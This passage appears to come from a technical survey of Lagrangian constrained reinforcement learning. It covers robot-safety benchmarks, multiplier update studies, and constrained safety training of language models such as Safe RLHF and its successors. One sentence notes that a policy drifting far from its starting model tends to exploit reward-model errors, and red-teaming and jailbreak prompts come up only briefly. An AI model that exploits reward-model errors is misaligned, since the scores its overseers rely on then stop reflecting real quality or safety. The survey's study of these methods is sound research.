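A benchmark avoids part of this problem by running every method in one codebase under the same settings. Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and co-authors released in 2023, keeps Safety Gym's navigation tasks and adds others, including robots with speed limits. Ji also led the paper on the OmniSafe library and is joint first author of the CUP paper, so results from these projects aren't fully independent of the newer algorithms.

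*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 72 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. Its eight algorithms all use the same network size and build on TRPO, so it includes TRPO-Lagrangian but not PPO-Lagrangian. In four representative settings, the Lagrangian methods were the safest, ahead of CPO and its variant PCPO, but they sacrificed reward, especially with complex robots. With robot arms, they struggled to learn the task at all.

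Two features of GUARD limit what we can conclude about TRPO-Lagrangian from this result. The family average includes two other algorithms, one of which uses a fixed barrier function instead of a learned multiplier. GUARD also sets the cost limit at zero. Since cost can't be negative, the update rule can never lower λ, and each unsafe step makes the agent permanently more cautious. That setting alone reduces reward somewhat. Even with the limit at zero, Zhao and colleagues found that none of the Lagrangian or CPO-type methods reliably reached zero violations.

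Several libraries let researchers run the algorithms themselves. OpenAI published its original code in 2019 as safety-starter-agents, which contains PPO, TRPO, their Lagrangian versions and CPO. It has since archived the code and plans no updates. OmniSafe has a much larger collection, including PID control of the multiplier, and researchers were still using it for new comparisons in 2026. SafePO covers single agents and groups of agents. FSRL focuses on fast training and includes algorithms that reuse old data.

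The same algorithm can behave differently across these libraries. They differ in clipping, in the use of Adam, and in the starting value of λ, which may be 0.001, as in SafePO's example, or 1. Batch size also matters because λ usually changes once per batch. Ten million steps allow 333 updates with batches of 30,000, as in Safety Gym, and 500 with batches of 20,000. With Adam and a step size of 0.035, the 167 extra updates could raise λ by almost 6.

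### Fixed, plain and PID multipliers on eight tasks

The most thorough test of the multiplier itself comes from Leiden University. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained PPO 2,480 times on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 35 million steps each time. Four were navigation tasks with the Point robot, and four were walking or running tasks with a speed limit. Every run used Stooke's correction for the scale of the gradients, so values of λ are roughly comparable across tasks.

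The first 2,000 runs kept λ fixed. For each task, Spoor and colleagues tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds each, and plotted the average return against the average cost over the last 5% of training. The curve shows roughly how much return PPO can get at each level of cost, and they used it to find the best fixed λ for a given cost limit. They used the other 480 runs to compare that fixed λ with the plain update and with PID control, at two cost limits per task.

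The table gives three of the eight tasks, with the return first and the cost second.

| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ | Plain update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | 0.59 / 8.88 | 1.98 / 10.68 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 5.49 / 20.36 |
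| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.82 | 2,746 / 22.26 | 2,965 / 16.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 283.79 | 2,940 / 315.36 | 3,366 / 386.97 |

The plain update won seven of the sixteen comparisons, PID won six and the fixed λ won two, where the winner is the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit. No method won on PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, because all three exceeded it. PID exceeded it clearly, but the plain update and the fixed λ did so by only about half a unit, which is less than the fixed λ's spread between seeds. The strict rule doesn't distinguish these near misses from PID's failure. Across all sixteen comparisons, the plain update exceeded the limit in four, never by more than 2.75, and the other two methods exceeded it in seven each.

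The ranking also changed with the limit. On the navigation tasks, the plain update won three of four comparisons at a limit of 10, and PID won three of four at 25.

The PID settings may explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues tested only one combination, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, and they say a wider search would tell us more. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds no more to λ than one extra update of the running sum would, so it provides almost no damping. In Stooke's successful runs, K_P was hundreds of times larger than K_I.

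The PID setting tested also changes λ very slowly. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, the best fixed λ was 4.67, and λ started at 1. For the running sum to raise λ that far, the cost would have had to average 21 above the limit over all 1,750 updates. The plain update could raise λ by the same amount in about 105 updates, even with Adam's small steps. We would expect a final cost like PID's 27.47 if λ was still too low when training ended. The study is therefore good evidence about this setting but weak evidence against PID control in general.

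The fixed λ wasn't a reliable upper bound either. On PointCircle1, where the robot runs in a circle, the λ chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing their curves, which can hide large differences between seeds.

One cost limit is a weak test because the return gained for each extra unit of cost, which is the slope of the curves, differs between tasks and can change along a curve. On PointCircle1, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On PointButton1, the slope is about the same everywhere. The curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

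That last shape conflicts with the theory, in which the best return plotted against the limit never bends upwards. The theory describes the best possible policy, whereas these curves show the averaged and smoothed results of the policies PPO found. They indicate what a method can achieve in practice, and a better algorithm could achieve a higher return at the same limit.

Where return depends only weakly on the cost limit, a method can be far too cautious and lose almost no return. On HalfCheetah, cutting the limit from 400 to 25 reduced the plain update's return by only 7%. Where return changes sharply with the limit, a method that runs slightly over the limit can look much better than one that keeps to it. On PointGoal1, cutting the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the plain update's return by 71%. The method that wins a comparison at one limit may therefore lose at another.

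Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at two or more limits, with at least one on a steep stretch and one on a flatter stretch. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 50 and 150 for PointButton1, where both limits are well above the 25 that Safety Gym used for every task.

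## How is the method used to train language models?

In 2023, researchers at Peking University used PPO-Lagrangian to train a chatbot, penalizing harmful answers instead of hazard steps. A simulator can count hazard steps, but there is no ready-made measure of helpfulness or harm, so the researchers had to learn both measures from human judgements.

Language models are usually fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard assumption is that people prefer the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the first answer's reward is 2 points higher, this probability is 88%. PPO then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The language model is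 the policy, each word or part of a word is an action, and a whole answer is an episode. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, since a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

When a language model is trained with a single reward, the people who compare its answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

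### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two judgements. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This scheme came from BeaverTails, a dataset Jiaming Ji and co-authors released earlier that year. The new labels became another public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and later papers train and test on both datasets. Separate questions also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

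The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model has to rank answers by harm and also show, by its sign, whether an answer is harmful at all. Its loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l)

where C_w is the cost of the more harmful answer, C_l is the cost of the other, and each s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point, by pushing harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

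Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d, which Dai and colleagues set at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The policy update is PPO with the usual division by 1 + λ. The multiplier changes through its logarithm:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

where α is the step size. This keeps λ positive without a floor at zero, but it makes a small λ sluggish. The change in λ is roughly αλ²(J_C − d), so the same violation moves λ about a hundred times less at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1. For J_C, the algorithm uses a moving average of the cost model's scores, which smooths out noise but delays the response.

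The KL penalty needs an adjustment too. If it counted only against the reward, the division by 1 + λ would weaken it whenever λ rose. Dai and colleagues therefore subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost. With K for the divergence and β for the strength of the penalty, the combined signal is

(r − βK/2 − λ(c + βK/2)) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − βK/2

and the pull towards the starting model is the same at every λ.

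### Results on Alpaca-7B in 2023

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it in three rounds, each with new answers, labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also tried to get harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the team's own evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of answers from the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges also found Beaver-v3 more helpful, by 364 Elo points. Elo ratings are based on pairwise wins, and a lead of this size corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

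New prompts and labels account for some of this gain, so the comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models to maximize r − νc with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Values of ν of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better.

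In theory, the gap should be smaller, because if λ settles at some value, training with a fixed penalty of that size targets the same policy. The seven values are widely spaced and may not include the best one. The formula for the fixed penalty also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so the runs may have differed in more than the multiplier.

Safe RLHF-V (Ji et al., 2025) extends the scheme to models that also take images as input. It again uses separate reward and cost models and a Lagrange multiplier.

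### Finding λ before training

Safe RLHF is expensive to run. PPO needs the policy, the starting model, the reward and cost models and two critics in memory at once, and the policy has to keep adapting to a changing λ, with the risk of oscillation familiar from robot tasks. The KL penalty makes a shortcut possible, because it gives the best policy for any λ a closed form:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − λc)/β)

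Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is the starting model. Suppose a prompt has two answers that are equally likely under π_ref, A with reward 2 and cost 1, and B with reward 0 and cost −1. With β = 1, the probability of A is σ(2 − 2λ).

| λ | Probability of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.76 |

If the limit is 0, the right multiplier λ is 1. Both answers then have r − λc = 1, so without the KL penalty any mixture of them would be equally good. Ties like this kept the agent in Calvo-Fullana's example switching between its two sites. With the KL penalty, the mixture closest to the starting model is best, and the cost falls smoothly as λ rises.

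This means that λ can come first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, minimise the function

D(λ) = β E_x[ln E_y exp((r − λc)/β)] + λd

where the answers y come from the starting model. D is convex, and its slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ, so at a minimum with λ above zero the cost equals the limit. In one demonstration, they drew 128 answers from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and found λ by gradient descent without training the language model. The policy then needs only one ordinary training run, on the reward r − λc. Huang and colleagues report that the calculation predicts the safety gains of the trained models well. One version of their method uses reward and safety models, and another uses only human comparisons.

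Other methods build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the closed form in reverse. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward and fits the policy directly to human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds a constraint in a method called C-DPO. C-DPO uses r − λc to relabel which answer in each pair is better, runs DPO on the new labels, measures the cost, adjusts λ and repeats. It avoids PPO but still trains a new policy for each λ.

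They tested it on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with a cost limit of 0. The table gives average scores, with the spread of the costs.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

C-DPO earned much more reward than Safe RLHF while staying within the cost limit. But the Safe RLHF model was built on the older Alpaca-7B, and its cost was far below the limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

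*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) splits the exponential into two factors, exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β). Its method, SACPO, first trains a model for helpfulness, then trains the result for safety with a KL penalty of strength β/λ relative to the helpful model. In theory the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and each step can use its own dataset and algorithm. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO beat Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

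The trade-off between reward and cost can also be applied when the model answers a prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) describes LARA, which finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts and leaves the language model unchanged. In its simplest use, the model writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. On Llama 3.2 3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required.

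LARA came close to SafeDPO, a 2025 method that builds the safety constraint into DPO-style training, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off of all the methods tested. That result suggests that alternating updates can still be worth the extra computation. The calculation of λ relies on samples from the starting model, so the estimate can be far off if those samples rarely include the answers that a trained policy would be likely to give. LARA's error bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β.

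### What a limit on average cost allows

In the example with answers A and B, the best policy within the limit gives the harmful answer half the time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. The number of hazard steps can't go below zero, but a very safe answer has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful one.

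In the C-DPO results, for example, the average cost at λ = 0.4 was −0.58, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of the answers would be harmful by the cost model's standard.

Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each answer is safe, so they constrained the average cost instead and used the limit d to control how often harmful answers occur. A limit of −3 leaves some margin, but how many harmful answers remain depends on how widely the costs vary.

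Peng and colleagues instead change the penalty. Their method, RePO, trains on reward alone for safe answers and penalizes only answers whose cost, c, is positive, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The penalty weight rises with the average of max(0, c) until it reaches a ceiling, and it never falls. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the limit on average cost even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

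The table compares the methods on two models. GPT-4 and the cost model judged answers to mostly different prompts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
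| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

RePO was the safest by both measures. With Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF had an average cost far below zero, but the cost model still classified 9% of its answers as harmful. Whether Safe RLHF or SACPO ranks higher on that model depends on the judge.

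The average cost is only an estimate, so a model that appears to meet the limit may in fact break it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method still learns a multiplier, but during training it adds a safety margin to the cost based on how much the costs vary. It then tests the trained model on held-out prompts and rejects it unless an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. At a 90% confidence level, the chance of accepting a model that breaks the limit is at most 10%. In 30 trials on a small Qwen model, every trained model passed the test and none broke the limit.

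This guarantee doesn't prevent safety compensation. Suppose a model with C-DPO's average of −0.58 and spread of 16.70 were tested on 4,000 prompts, the number HC-RLHF used in one experiment. The upper bound would be −0.58 + 1.28 × 16.70/√4,000, or about −0.24, so the model would pass even if nearly half its answers were harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but people trying to provoke harmful answers will send a different mix.

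*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its basic rule is that the trained model may not exceed any cost level more often than a reference model does. This prevents many harmless answers from offsetting a few terrible ones, but the constraint is weak if the reference model is poor. The method can also give extra weight to the worst answers. In tests, it produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

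### When the cost model is wrong

All these constraints rely on the cost model's scores. In Safe RLHF's first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful, but the cost models in the next two rounds were only about 85% accurate. HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models on comparisons alone, without the safe and harmful labels, so that training does not tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and harmful.

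Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. One example is an answer telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. They consider it safe, but the cost model rated it unsafe. Of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers tested, the cost model marked 94 as safe. Their own classifier marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those.

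The size of this failure is hard to reconcile with Peng's results, in which a Safe RLHF cost model classified 91% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Pandit's prompts included jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, but that alone may not explain a drop from 91% to 9%.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking loss. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. But the loss in the Safe RLHF paper applies the labels to both answers in every pair, so the labels and comparisons grow in influence at the same rate. If rankings and labels agreed and the network could score each answer freely, training would push every safe answer's score below zero. The human verdicts are therefore better evidence against the cost model than this argument.

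Pandit and colleagues instead use a classifier trained directly on safe and harmful labels, and a fixed penalty on any average cost above the limit, much like P3O's. Their guarantee requires a large λ, but in practice they choose a moderate one by experiment. They object that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety only on average over training. This is a fair criticism of the alternating updates, but it applies less to dualization, because with a KL penalty the best policy for the right λ itself meets the limit. They also acknowledge that their own constraint limits only the average cost across answers.

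On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new model to Safe RLHF, with win rates of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The new model changed both the classifier and the penalty, so these results don't show which change helped.

### Use in deployed models

It is unclear whether any developer has trained a widely used chatbot with a learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of the alternative, where developers adjust the weights between separate signals by hand. Most of the experiments with multipliers used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers may train much larger models differently.
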